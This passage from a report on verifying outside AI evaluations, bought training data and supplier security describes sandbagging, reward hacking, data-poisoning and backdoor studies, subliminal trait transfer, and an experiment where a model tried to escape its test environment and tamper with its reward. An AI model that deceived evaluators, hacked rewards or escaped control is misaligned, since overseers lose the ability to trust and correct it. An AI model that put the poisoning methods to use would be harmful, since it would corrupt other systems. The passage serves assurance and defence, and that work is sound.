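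The two positions suit different claims. For a claim that a model can't complete a hacking task, the playbook's checks on harness, budget and scoring matter most, though sandbagging could still invalidate the result. For a claim that a model won't deceive its developers, Apollo has the better argument, since a well-behaved model and one that suspects it is being tested could produce the same transcript. Apollo wants governments to count this deeper access as "state of the art" under the EU Code. The table above places the right to fine-tune in AL3, so a lab that offered only AL2 access could meet one reading of the Code but fail Apollo's.

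### What evaluators take on trust from the lab

Evaluators depend on labs for facts they can't observe. Before GPT-5 was released in 2025, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and exposed many cases of cheating.

That conclusion was only as reliable as the reasoning METR read. If a lab had rewarded a model during training for harmless-looking thoughts, reviewers could read every transcript and still miss a problem. METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities and the review's results were not misleading.

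Relying on an outside evaluator can become circular. A lab may cite the evaluator's finding when it tells the public that its model is safe, even though that finding depends on the lab's own statement that, for example, the test questions were not in the training data. If that statement is wrong, the outside test adds no protection against the mistake, however carefully the evaluator worked.

The lab should treat its answers as complementary controls. Someone should search the training data for the evaluator's questions, save the search and its date, and sign the answer. The evaluator can then ask to see the record. A researcher's memory that nobody used those questions is much weaker evidence.

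METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report relied even more on the lab. Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment was low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it didn't know about was very unlikely. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence Anthropic presented, but they couldn't check that evidence against Anthropic's records.

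METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic can cite this review to support its overall conclusion, but not as confirmation that its models are aligned. The argument from limited abilities will also weaken as models become more capable.

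METR had much deeper access for its next assessment, which concerned AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but it thought Anthropic's models of July 15 might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them doesn't show what the extra access achieved.

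Access to confidential evidence didn't remove METR's uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outside readers have to trust METR's judgement of it.

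A reviewer can accept a report's conclusion and still reject the argument for it. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that an earlier risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Before quoting a review, a lab should check whether the reviewer endorsed the conclusion, the argument, or both.

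### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues call their four levels of assurance AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and make a recommendation for each.

| Level | How the auditor reaches a conclusion | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | A starting point for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
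| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines a wider range of systems, processes and risks | Research and early pilots, because it isn't yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Has enough evidence to rule out material deception by the company | Research and early pilots, because it isn't yet feasible |

METR's October review would reach AAL-1 at best, because METR had to accept Anthropic's account of the facts. Its November work was closer to AAL-2.

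Access levels, which describe what an evaluator could see, are easy to confuse with assurance levels, which describe how much a reader can conclude. An evaluator might have full white-box (AL3) access to one model for three days and never learn that the lab's staff were using a more capable one. That evaluator could give readers little assurance about the company.

### A test with a head start

On December 1, 2026, UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports that both models solved its simulation of a well-defended company network. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier simulated networks contained a weak route for models to find, but according to the paper, nobody planted one in Zero Energy.

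Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model extra access at the start.

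Twelve successes in a row are good evidence about the test as UK AISI ran it. If the true success rate were below about 83 per cent, 12 in a row would happen less than one time in ten (0.83^12 ≈ 0.1), by the same formula that auditors can use for clean samples. But if the error was present in every run, repeating the test would not have corrected it.

An attacker who starts without the extra access has to gain it first, or find a way around it. The chance of a complete break-in that uses it is then

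chance of gaining the access × chance of finishing the attack from there

UK AISI's result shows the second number is high. If the first were 50 per cent, the model would still break in about half the time, which would be alarming at this price.

UK AISI could settle much of this by reading the transcripts. Any run in which the model never used the extra access still counts in full. If the model used it in every run, the institute could correct the setup and repeat a few of them. The comparison between models may still be valid without a repeat. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the setup error can't explain why the newer models did better.

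The error made the models look more dangerous, so OpenAI has little reason to wait for a correction before strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, and UK AISI considers the result consistent with that rating. OpenAI can't use the result to judge whether those safeguards work, because they were off during the test. The result is also weak evidence of how an attack would go against a company whose security staff were watching for an intruder. UK AISI tested a pre-release version, so OpenAI should confirm that the released model is the same before applying the figures to it.

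### Three ways to check a result

A lab that can't watch a test can still check parts of it afterwards. Re-scoring a sample takes the least work. Suppose an evaluator ran 200 tasks and marked 120 of them, or 60 per cent, as successes. A specialist at the lab reads 40 of the successes, chosen at random, and finds that the model cheated in 6. If the other successes are similar, about 18 of the 120 are false, and the real success rate is about 51 per cent.

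The specialist should also read a sample of the failures. Rereading only the successes can lower the score but never raise it, which makes the lab's model look safer. The failures may include refusals, crashed tools and tasks that nobody could have solved, none of which is evidence that the model lacks the skill.

Re-scoring can't reveal a faulty test environment, because the transcripts all come from that environment. To check the environment, the lab has to rerun some of the tasks in one it has set up itself. It should expect the two results to differ somewhat by chance. If the model's true success rate is 60 per cent, a fresh run of 40 tasks will usually give a result between about 45 and 75 per cent, so a result of 50 per cent would not show that the evaluator had made a mistake.

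The lab can also plant cases where it already knows the answer. It might train a copy of the model to sandbag, deliberately failing chemistry questions it could answer, then send that copy to the evaluator along with ordinary versions. If the evaluator reports that the copy is bad at chemistry, the lab learns that a low score on this test doesn't rule out sandbagging. The lab and the evaluator should agree in advance that the lab may do this, but the lab shouldn't say when.

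Planted cases can test the scoring too. Suppose the lab adds 10 transcripts with known cheating, and the evaluator's reviewers catch 8 of them, along with 24 real cases. If they catch real cheating at the same rate, there were about 30 real cases (24 ÷ 0.8), and they missed about 6. The true number is probably higher, because people tend to plant kinds of cheating they already know how to recognise.

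Commissioning a second team costs the most, but it can find errors that nobody thought to plant. It is most useful if the team brings its own tasks, harness and graders. Two teams can agree and both be wrong if they rely on the same mistaken statement from the lab.

A second set of tests can weaken a conclusion that the first seemed to support. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. With only this result, a lab might have told customers that a well-defended network was safe from the model. UK AISI's test makes that claim much harder to defend, even though the two teams may have meant different things by "hardened" and UK AISI's models had a head start.

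Irregular also tested evasion, which UK AISI could not properly measure on an undefended network. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent, although Astra was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws. Together, the two results suggest that an alert security team might still stop attacks that defences alone would not. Neither Irregular nor UK AISI tested this directly on Zero Energy, so a lab could not claim it yet, but it is a reason to run another test with defenders present.

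### Whether labs act on what evaluators find

An accurate finding protects nobody if the lab ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of what happened after outsiders reported problems. It covered 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classed 211 of the findings as credible safety hazards under the labs' own safety frameworks, and 179 met its criteria for significant risk.

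For 154 of those 179 findings, or 86 per cent, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly credited the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 hazards, but only one case led to binding action.

A lab that fixed a flaw quietly, or without naming the evaluator, would count as not having responded, so the 86 per cent figure doesn't measure how often labs do nothing. Many of the reports also came from researchers the lab hadn't hired, and a lab may pay more attention to a test it commissioned. But outsiders can't tell a quiet fix from no fix, so they have little reason to assume a lab has dealt with a problem just because it knew about it.

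The Belfer Center paper suggests formal mechanisms for response, repair and follow-up, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, energy and finance. A lab could adopt a simple version without waiting for a regulator. For each adverse finding, it would publish whether it accepts the finding, what it changed and who confirmed that the change worked. If the lab retrains the model, the evaluator would need to repeat the tests the model passed as well as the one it failed, because the earlier results describe a model the lab no longer offers.

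## Checking data and labels that someone else produced

A lab can repeat an outside test that goes wrong, but bad training data is harder to fix because the model may already have learned from it by the time anyone notices. The lab therefore has to check bought data before training and plan for the check to miss something.

### From the guidelines to the training run

Suppose a lab orders a million examples to train a model to recognise dangerous medical advice. Each example is a chatbot's answer with a label, "safe" or "harmful". The lab writes guidelines that define the two labels, and the supplier recruits people to apply them. The supplier's reviewers check some of the work and send back what they reject. The supplier then delivers the labels in batches, and the lab runs its acceptance test on each batch before training.

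Recruitment can be quick and impersonal. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article in Chinese about people who train AI models, follows a former journalist under the pseudonym Katya. An AI interviewed her for Mercor. She then had to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what makes an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed it. When Mercor offered her another project, she had 45 minutes between the contract and the introductory session.

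Nobody told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for. This kind of secrecy protects the lab's plans, but it also removes a check on the labeling guidelines. A nurse might point out that the guidelines don't mention children's doses if told that the labels will train a chatbot for parents, but has less reason to think of it when shown only isolated answers.

### Hidden questions and repeated labels

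To measure how accurate labellers are, a supplier or a lab can mix questions with known answers into the ordinary work. If a labeller gets 45 out of 50 right, the best estimate of their accuracy is 90 per cent, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 79 to 96 per cent. Much shorter tests are enough to catch people who pay no attention. With two labels to choose from, someone who picks at random will get at least 9 out of 10 right only about one time in a hundred:

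(10 + 1) / 2^10 ≈ 0.011

The lab should write some of these questions itself and hide the answers from the supplier. Otherwise, a supplier under pressure could make sure its labellers do well on the hidden questions and neglect the rest.

Another control is to have several people label the same item and take the majority vote. If three labellers are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time:

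0.8^3 + 3 × 0.8^2 × 0.2 = 0.896

If five labellers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote will be correct about 94 per cent of the time. But if they all make the same mistakes, the majority vote is no more accurate than a single labeller.

A simple vote also counts a careless labeller's answer as much as an expert's. Statistical models can instead weight each labeller by reliability. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, a labeller with accuracy *a* multiplies the odds in favour of their chosen label by *a*/(1 − *a*). Suppose a doctor who is right 95 per cent of the time labels an answer "harmful", and two students who are each right 70 per cent of the time label it "safe". The doctor's label counts for 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the students' labels together count for (0.7/0.3)^2 ≈ 5.4. The odds are therefore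 about 3.5 to 1 that the answer is harmful, even though the majority labelled it safe.

The lab can estimate each labeller's accuracy from hidden questions, or from the labels themselves using the Dawid–Skene model. The simplest version takes the majority answers as provisionally correct and scores each labeller against them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to labellers with high scores, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing. The method needs no known answers, but it can go badly wrong if most labellers share a misconception, because it will then treat a labeller who is right as unreliable.

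### Measuring agreement

Suppliers may report how often two labellers agreed, but this percentage can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Two people who each mark 95 per cent of answers "safe" at random, without reading them, will agree about 90 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

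A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, separately reviewed 169 suspicious software fixes and judged whether each was wrong.

| | Sonnet: wrong | Sonnet: not wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus: wrong | 56 | 4 | 60 |
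| Opus: not wrong | 32 | 77 | 109 |
| Total | 88 | 81 | 169 |

The models agreed on 56 + 77 = 133 of the 169 fixes, or 78.7 per cent. To find the chance agreement, multiply the proportions of fixes that each model called wrong, do the same for "not wrong", and add the results:

(60/169 × 88/169) + (109/169 × 81/169) ≈ 0.494

κ = (0.787 − 0.494) / (1 − 0.494) ≈ 0.58

An agreement rate of 79 per cent is therefore a little more than halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Kappa can't show which model was right about the 36 disputed fixes, so a lab in this position should have a person examine them.

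The lab also needs to check some of the items that everyone agreed on. Rajan gave 40 of the fixes to a fresh copy of Opus, which agreed with the original Opus review 90 per cent of the time, for a kappa of 0.77. No person labelled any of the 40, and two copies of the same model probably make some of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

In another part of the work, a model judged whether new software tests would catch particular wrong fixes, and Rajan ran the tests to check. Of the 61 favourable verdicts that running the tests could settle, 30 were wrong. When someone can check an item directly, by running a program or looking up a dose in a reference book, the lab will learn more from checking a sample that way than from collecting more opinions.

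### Labellers who use AI to do the work

If three labellers ask the same chatbot the same question, the lab pays for the same judgment three times, and the labellers' measured agreement (kappa) may be very high.

*Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets* describes a Swiss study in which 44 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, summarised medical research. The researchers found signs that ChatGPT had written some of the text the workers submitted.

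*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) found that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI in their training work. One contractor reported seeing it "all the time". Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

The people who review the contractors' work are not allowed to use AI-detection software, because their instructions describe it as unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. They are also not allowed to tell a contractor suspected of using AI what raised the suspicion, since that would make the next case harder to spot.

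The dismissals are evidence that this control sometimes works, but they don't show how many cases it misses. A lab could measure this by planting AI-written answers, just as it can plant known cheating to check an evaluator's scoring. Without such a test, a contract that bans AI use is Type 1 evidence at best.

Labellers also help one another avoid detection. According to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, many belong to clandestine WhatsApp groups where they learn to use AI models for the work, disguise their location and keep several accounts. Multiple accounts are a particular problem for repeated labelling, because two supposedly independent labels may come from one person. The lab should ask how the supplier links accounts to real people. It can also look for accounts that often make the same unusual mistakes, which are better evidence of a single user than matching correct answers,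 since two careful people will agree on many of those.

### Deliberate corruption

Hidden questions will usually expose careless labellers, who make mistakes on all kinds of items. They can also expose crude sabotage, such as that of a contractor who told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. But someone with a specific aim could label nearly everything correctly, including every hidden question, and corrupt only a few items.

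Security researchers call this data poisoning. One possible aim is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to plant a backdoor in a model. They came from UK AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input.

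Poisoning worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. For the largest models, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

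The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, for which labs often buy data. They taught models to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Souly and colleagues mention that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply this data, but add that how feasible this is in practice has been studied less.

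The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour in models much smaller than today's best. In one experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. The team did not test whether backdoors from early training would survive the later stages that turn a model into a usable assistant.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the initial training data, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When poisoned text made up 0.1 per cent of the initial data, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. With another kind of trigger, the figure was 10.5 per cent. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary ability tests, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

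But this attack needed far more than 250 documents. In one run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the less effective trigger, the model ran the command on only 1.4 per cent of the prompts. A lab shouldn't assume that 250 poisoned documents are always enough for an attack to work, or that fewer are always safe.

Bigger models were more vulnerable in these experiments, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that bigger models recovered better. Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one company over its rival. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the bias, while models at least about ten times larger kept less than 15 per cent. The effect of size may depend on what the attacker wants the model to learn.

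Graf and colleagues also estimated that an attempt to plant a comment on a randomly chosen web page has about a 0.13 per cent chance of getting the comment into a training set. The chance is low for one page, but software can post many comments. When a lab trains on text from the open web, anyone who can write on a page is in effect a supplier.

### Finding 250 bad items in a million

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 bad items among the lab's million labelled answers. The lab picks 1,000 at random and has experts read them. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad item is

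1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.22

or 22 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the lab needs a sample of about 12,000. The experts may also fail to recognise a bad item when they read it, because one odd label looks like an ordinary mistake. If they recognise only one in ten, they have to read ten times as many.

| Items read | Chance of finding one if experts recognise every bad item | Chance if they recognise one in ten |
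|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22% | 2.5% |
| 12,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 120,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

An ordinary acceptance test checks far too few items for this purpose. By the auditors' formula for clean samples, finding no errors in 230 items supports a claim that fewer than 1 per cent are bad. A dataset of a million items could still contain nearly 10,000 bad ones. That may be acceptable for careless mistakes, which tend to be scattered and can partly cancel out, but not for 250 items that all teach the model the same thing.

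A lab should use software to search the whole dataset for odd phrases or repeated patterns. But Hu and colleagues warn that such filters have little to detect when poisoned text is written as ordinary prose.

If the lab records which account labelled each item, finding one bad item can help it find others. For example, suppose all 250 of the attacker's items came from one account that labelled 1,000 answers. If an expert happens to recognise one of them, the lab can find the other 249 by checking the rest of that account's work. The lab can also limit how much any one person contributes. With a limit of 100 items, the attacker would need at least three accounts, although some labellers already have several.

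### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Sometimes the data may contain nothing for an expert to recognise. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with a certain trait generates data that seems unrelated to the trait, and a "student" model trained on that data picks up the trait. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original example, by Cloud and colleagues, in which a model instructed to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The preference carried over when both models came from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

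Dubiński and colleagues tested more worrying traits. They made a teacher model cheat at computer chess and trained students only on number sequences it had written. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. In another experiment, the teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student answered in French 23.5 per cent of the time for women's names and never for men's.

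The chess students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to many possible next tokens. A supplier normally delivers only the finished text, so a lab's model trained on bought text would not have this advantage. Two of the team's other experiments used text alone, and one failed while the other succeeded. In the successful one, a student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved at counting letters from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent.

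A contractor who secretly uses ChatGPT to write training data for OpenAI might be a greater concern than one who uses a rival's model, because the model that wrote the data may be related to the one trained on it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also finds weaker transfer between different models. None of these experiments tested the mixture of human-written and AI-written labels that a lab would buy.

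Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small add-on to the model. If that is right, a lab that trains the whole model faces less risk. However, Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its method.

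Paraphrasing the data is not a reliable remedy. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models still acquired traits from paraphrased data in many set-ups. A modified training method reduced the transfer and kept much of the intended learning. Until such methods are better established, the lab should at least require suppliers to declare which model wrote any machine-generated data.

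### Faults in bought training environments

Labs also buy environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks such as making a table of sales by region. A grader, usually software, checks whether the model succeeded. The grader's result has the same role as a human label, and a faulty grader can repeat its mistake every time the model attempts the task.

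For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at labs and environment companies about this market. A task typically costs between $200 and $2,000, and the computing needed to train on it costs about $2,400 by one estimate. Buyers' most consistent concern was reward hacking. They also worried that tasks no model solved might be impossible. To rule that out, a supplier can ask someone who hasn't seen the answer to solve the task.

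Suppliers sell many environments without exclusive rights, which cost four to five times as much. Several labs may therefore train models on the same environment, and those models may pick up the same fault. A lab that finds a mistake should tell the supplier, which can then warn its other customers.

In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W draws on experience training Google's Gemini models to describe typical faults. In one example, a simulated sales database returns outdated information. The model makes a sensible decision based on it, loses reward and learns to avoid the correct procedure. In another, a customer-service model is rewarded for marking complaints as resolved, so it learns to do that without helping the customer. As a rule of thumb, Auriel W recommends that the team fix the environment before blaming the model if the environment causes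 more than 5 per cent of attempts to fail.

Audits of public task collections have found much higher rates of faulty tasks:

- In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), AI models found ways to pass 22 per cent of 1,860 command-line tasks without solving them.
- *Veritas* (2026) reports that 36 of 106 programming tasks gave full marks to a fix with one part missing. In a set of 70 science tasks, only 3 accepted a corrupted result.
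- *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an overhaul of 731 programming tasks in which engineers repaired or removed 480, or 66 per cent.

These rates measure different faults, and private environments may be better or worse. The results also depend on which model looks for the faults. Rajan used two AI models to look for wrong fixes that would pass the tests in the same 49 tasks. The older model succeeded on 22.4 per cent of the tasks and the newer one on 57.8 per cent. Rajan also found wrong fixes that passed in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-Bench Pro V2, after its overhaul. A supplier's clean audit therefore goes out of date as models improve, and a lab should repeat it with a model at least as capable as the one it plans to train.

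Faulty graders have already let bad examples into training data. Rajan examined 873 software fixes from data that developers had used to train an open coding model. Every fix had passed its tests but differed from the reference solution. An AI reviewer judged 60 of them, or 6.9 per cent, to be wrong. One simply checked for the exact input that the test used.

To see what such faults can do to a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. The experiment used a high concentration of bad environments, so a lab can't infer from it how much harm a few in a large collection would do.

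Anthropic had trouble keeping faults out of its normal training as well. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic has not disclosed how many of the faulty environments came from suppliers. But a lab that can miss faults in environments built by its own staff has little reason to accept a supplier's environments without checking them.

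### What the lab has to do itself

The supplier's provenance records should also show who reviewed each item and whether an AI model helped write it. Only the lab can record which training runs used the item, and when. Hu and colleagues want developers to treat the origin of training data as part of a model's security.

The lab should also calculate a cryptographic hash of each file on delivery and again just before training. A hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. If the two hashes match, that is strong evidence that nobody has tampered with the file since delivery, though the labels may have been wrong from the start.

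A lab should use different suppliers for producing training data and for checking it. A company that writes both the training examples and the final test can make the same mistake in each, and the model will get a good score for learning it. The lab can also use different suppliers for successive stages of training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a later stage with clean data deactivated a backdoor from an earlier one. But the backdoors that Hu and colleagues studied survived several clean stages, so this is a useful extra precaution that can't be relied on to remove every backdoor.

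Buying the same kind of data from several suppliers may also help. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), Narang and colleagues used several datasets for the same task to stop a model from expressing a hidden trait that only a minority of the datasets carried. This would not work if the suppliers all hired the same people, and the contractor who told Cox about sabotaging labels had worked on models for various AI companies.

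Before using a new batch in a large training run, the lab can compare two small models, one trained with the batch and one without. If the model trained with the batch refuses more medical questions or cheats more often, the lab has found a problem that people might have missed when checking items individually. But this test will reveal a backdoor only if someone happens to use the trigger, and a small model may not show a fault that would appear in a larger one. For agents, Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking risky commands before the model can run them, which can stop an attack even if nobody knows the trigger.

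The lab also needs to be able to undo its mistakes. Deleting a batch from storage doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in a training run for Claude Mythos Preview, returned to a version of the model saved three days earlier, and changed the environments before continuing. It could do this because it had noticed the problem quickly and had saved a version before the model learned the behaviour.

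Suppose a lab adds a bad batch of data on day 9 of a training run and discovers the fault on day 20. It has to go back to the version of the model saved on day 8 and repeat 12 days of training. If the batch was part of the initial training data, the lab may have to restart from the beginning. It therefore makes sense to add data from a new supplier late in training, when removing it means repeating less training. The lab should also practise on a small model by choosing a harmless batch and timing how long staff take to find every run that used it and retrain without it.

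The search has to include data that the affected model generated. If the lab used that model to produce examples for its successor, those examples may pass on the fault even after the lab has deleted the original batch.

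## Breaches that arrive through a supplier's supplier

A lab that buys training data has to send the supplier labelling guidelines, sample answers and marking rubrics, which together can reveal a lot about how the lab trains its models. The supplier keeps them on computers that run software from many other organisations, most of which the lab has never dealt with. In March 2026, attackers tampered with one such piece of software, and Mercor, which recruits experts to write training data for several leading labs, was among the victims.

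### From a security scanner to Mercor

The attack started with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. The developers of LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI models from different companies, ran Trivy automatically when preparing each release. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers appear to have used a compromised copy of Trivy to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials. On March 24, they uploaded two malicious versions of the library to PyPI, the registry for Python software.

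The malicious code searched each computer for passwords, cloud keys and database credentials, and sent what it found to the attackers. The two versions were available for about 40 minutes. VentureBeat (2026) reports nearly 47,000 downloads in that time. An outside company using the package was the first to alert PyPI, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

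In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name three weaknesses that made the theft possible. Every step of the release process ran in the same environment. That environment held long-lived publishing credentials, which any step could read. The process also did not require a specific version of Trivy, so it could automatically pick up a compromised one.

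On March 31, Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" the attack had affected. Extortionists using the name Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data and offered it for sale. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that it was unclear how the group had got the data and that Mercor did not answer her specific questions about the group's claims.

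Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. Contractors on Meta projects could not log hours. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* describes one project whose staff learned only that Meta was reassessing the project's scope. OpenAI investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data but kept its projects running. Anthropic had not commented publicly by early April.

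Accounts of the breach often mix what the companies have confirmed with what attackers and plaintiffs claim.

| Claim | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM | LiteLLM | Confirmed |
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Mercor | Confirmed |
| Attackers took about four terabytes, including source code, a user database, and videos of interviews | Lapsus$, and people suing Mercor | Alleged |
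| The breach exposed personal details of more than 40,000 people | People suing Mercor | Alleged |
| Mercor did not use multi-factor authentication or encrypt sensitive data | A contractor suing Mercor | Alleged |
| The stolen files reveal how labs train their models | Press reports | Unconfirmed |

The last claim matters most to the labs, and the reporting on it conflicts. VentureBeat states as fact that attackers stole material about Meta's training methods, whereas The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports only that the breach may have exposed such material. Meta's pause is weak evidence either way, because a cautious customer would stop work before it knew what the attackers had taken.

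The breach does not seem to have done Mercor lasting commercial harm. By July, the company was in talks to raise money at a $20 billion valuation, twice that of the previous October. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers, though it reports that Mercor lost Meta's business because of the breach. *USA* (Bindley, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, counted at least seven class-action lawsuits by late April. No court appears to have ruled on them by early December.

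### How far a customer can see

Suppose a lab had asked Mercor for a SOC 2 report in February 2026 and received one that used the carve-out method, which excludes sub-suppliers' controls from the examination. The lab might have learned from it that Mercor depended on a cloud company, and could then have asked for that company's own report.

It would probably not have learned about LiteLLM. A carve-out covers companies that perform part of the service, whereas a library is software that the supplier runs itself. The service auditor would cover it under the supplier's controls on installing and updating software, and might test those controls without listing any libraries. The inclusive method would not have helped much. The auditor would have tested the cloud company's controls but had no reason to visit the developers of a free library or ask which scanner they used.

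The lab also has fewer rights at each step down the supply chain. It has a contract with its data supplier, so it can ask questions and perhaps send an auditor. The supplier may have no contract with the developers of a free library it uses, and so no right to question them or to be told promptly about a breach. Those developers may be in the same position with their scanner. The lab is three steps away from that scanner and is unlikely to know it exists.

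A lab can't investigate every program its suppliers use, but it could ask each supplier which outside software runs on systems that hold the lab's files or the credentials to access them. LiteLLM would be an obvious program to look for, because programs that connect to AI services often have access to the keys for those services. The lab could then ask how the supplier checks updates to those programs.

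### LiteLLM's certificates and the Delve allegations

TechInformed found that LiteLLM's website claimed a SOC 2 Type 2 report and certification under ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. TechCrunch reported that LiteLLM had obtained both with help from Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for security audits. Days earlier, an anonymous writer had accused Delve of helping customers get unsubstantiated audit reports.

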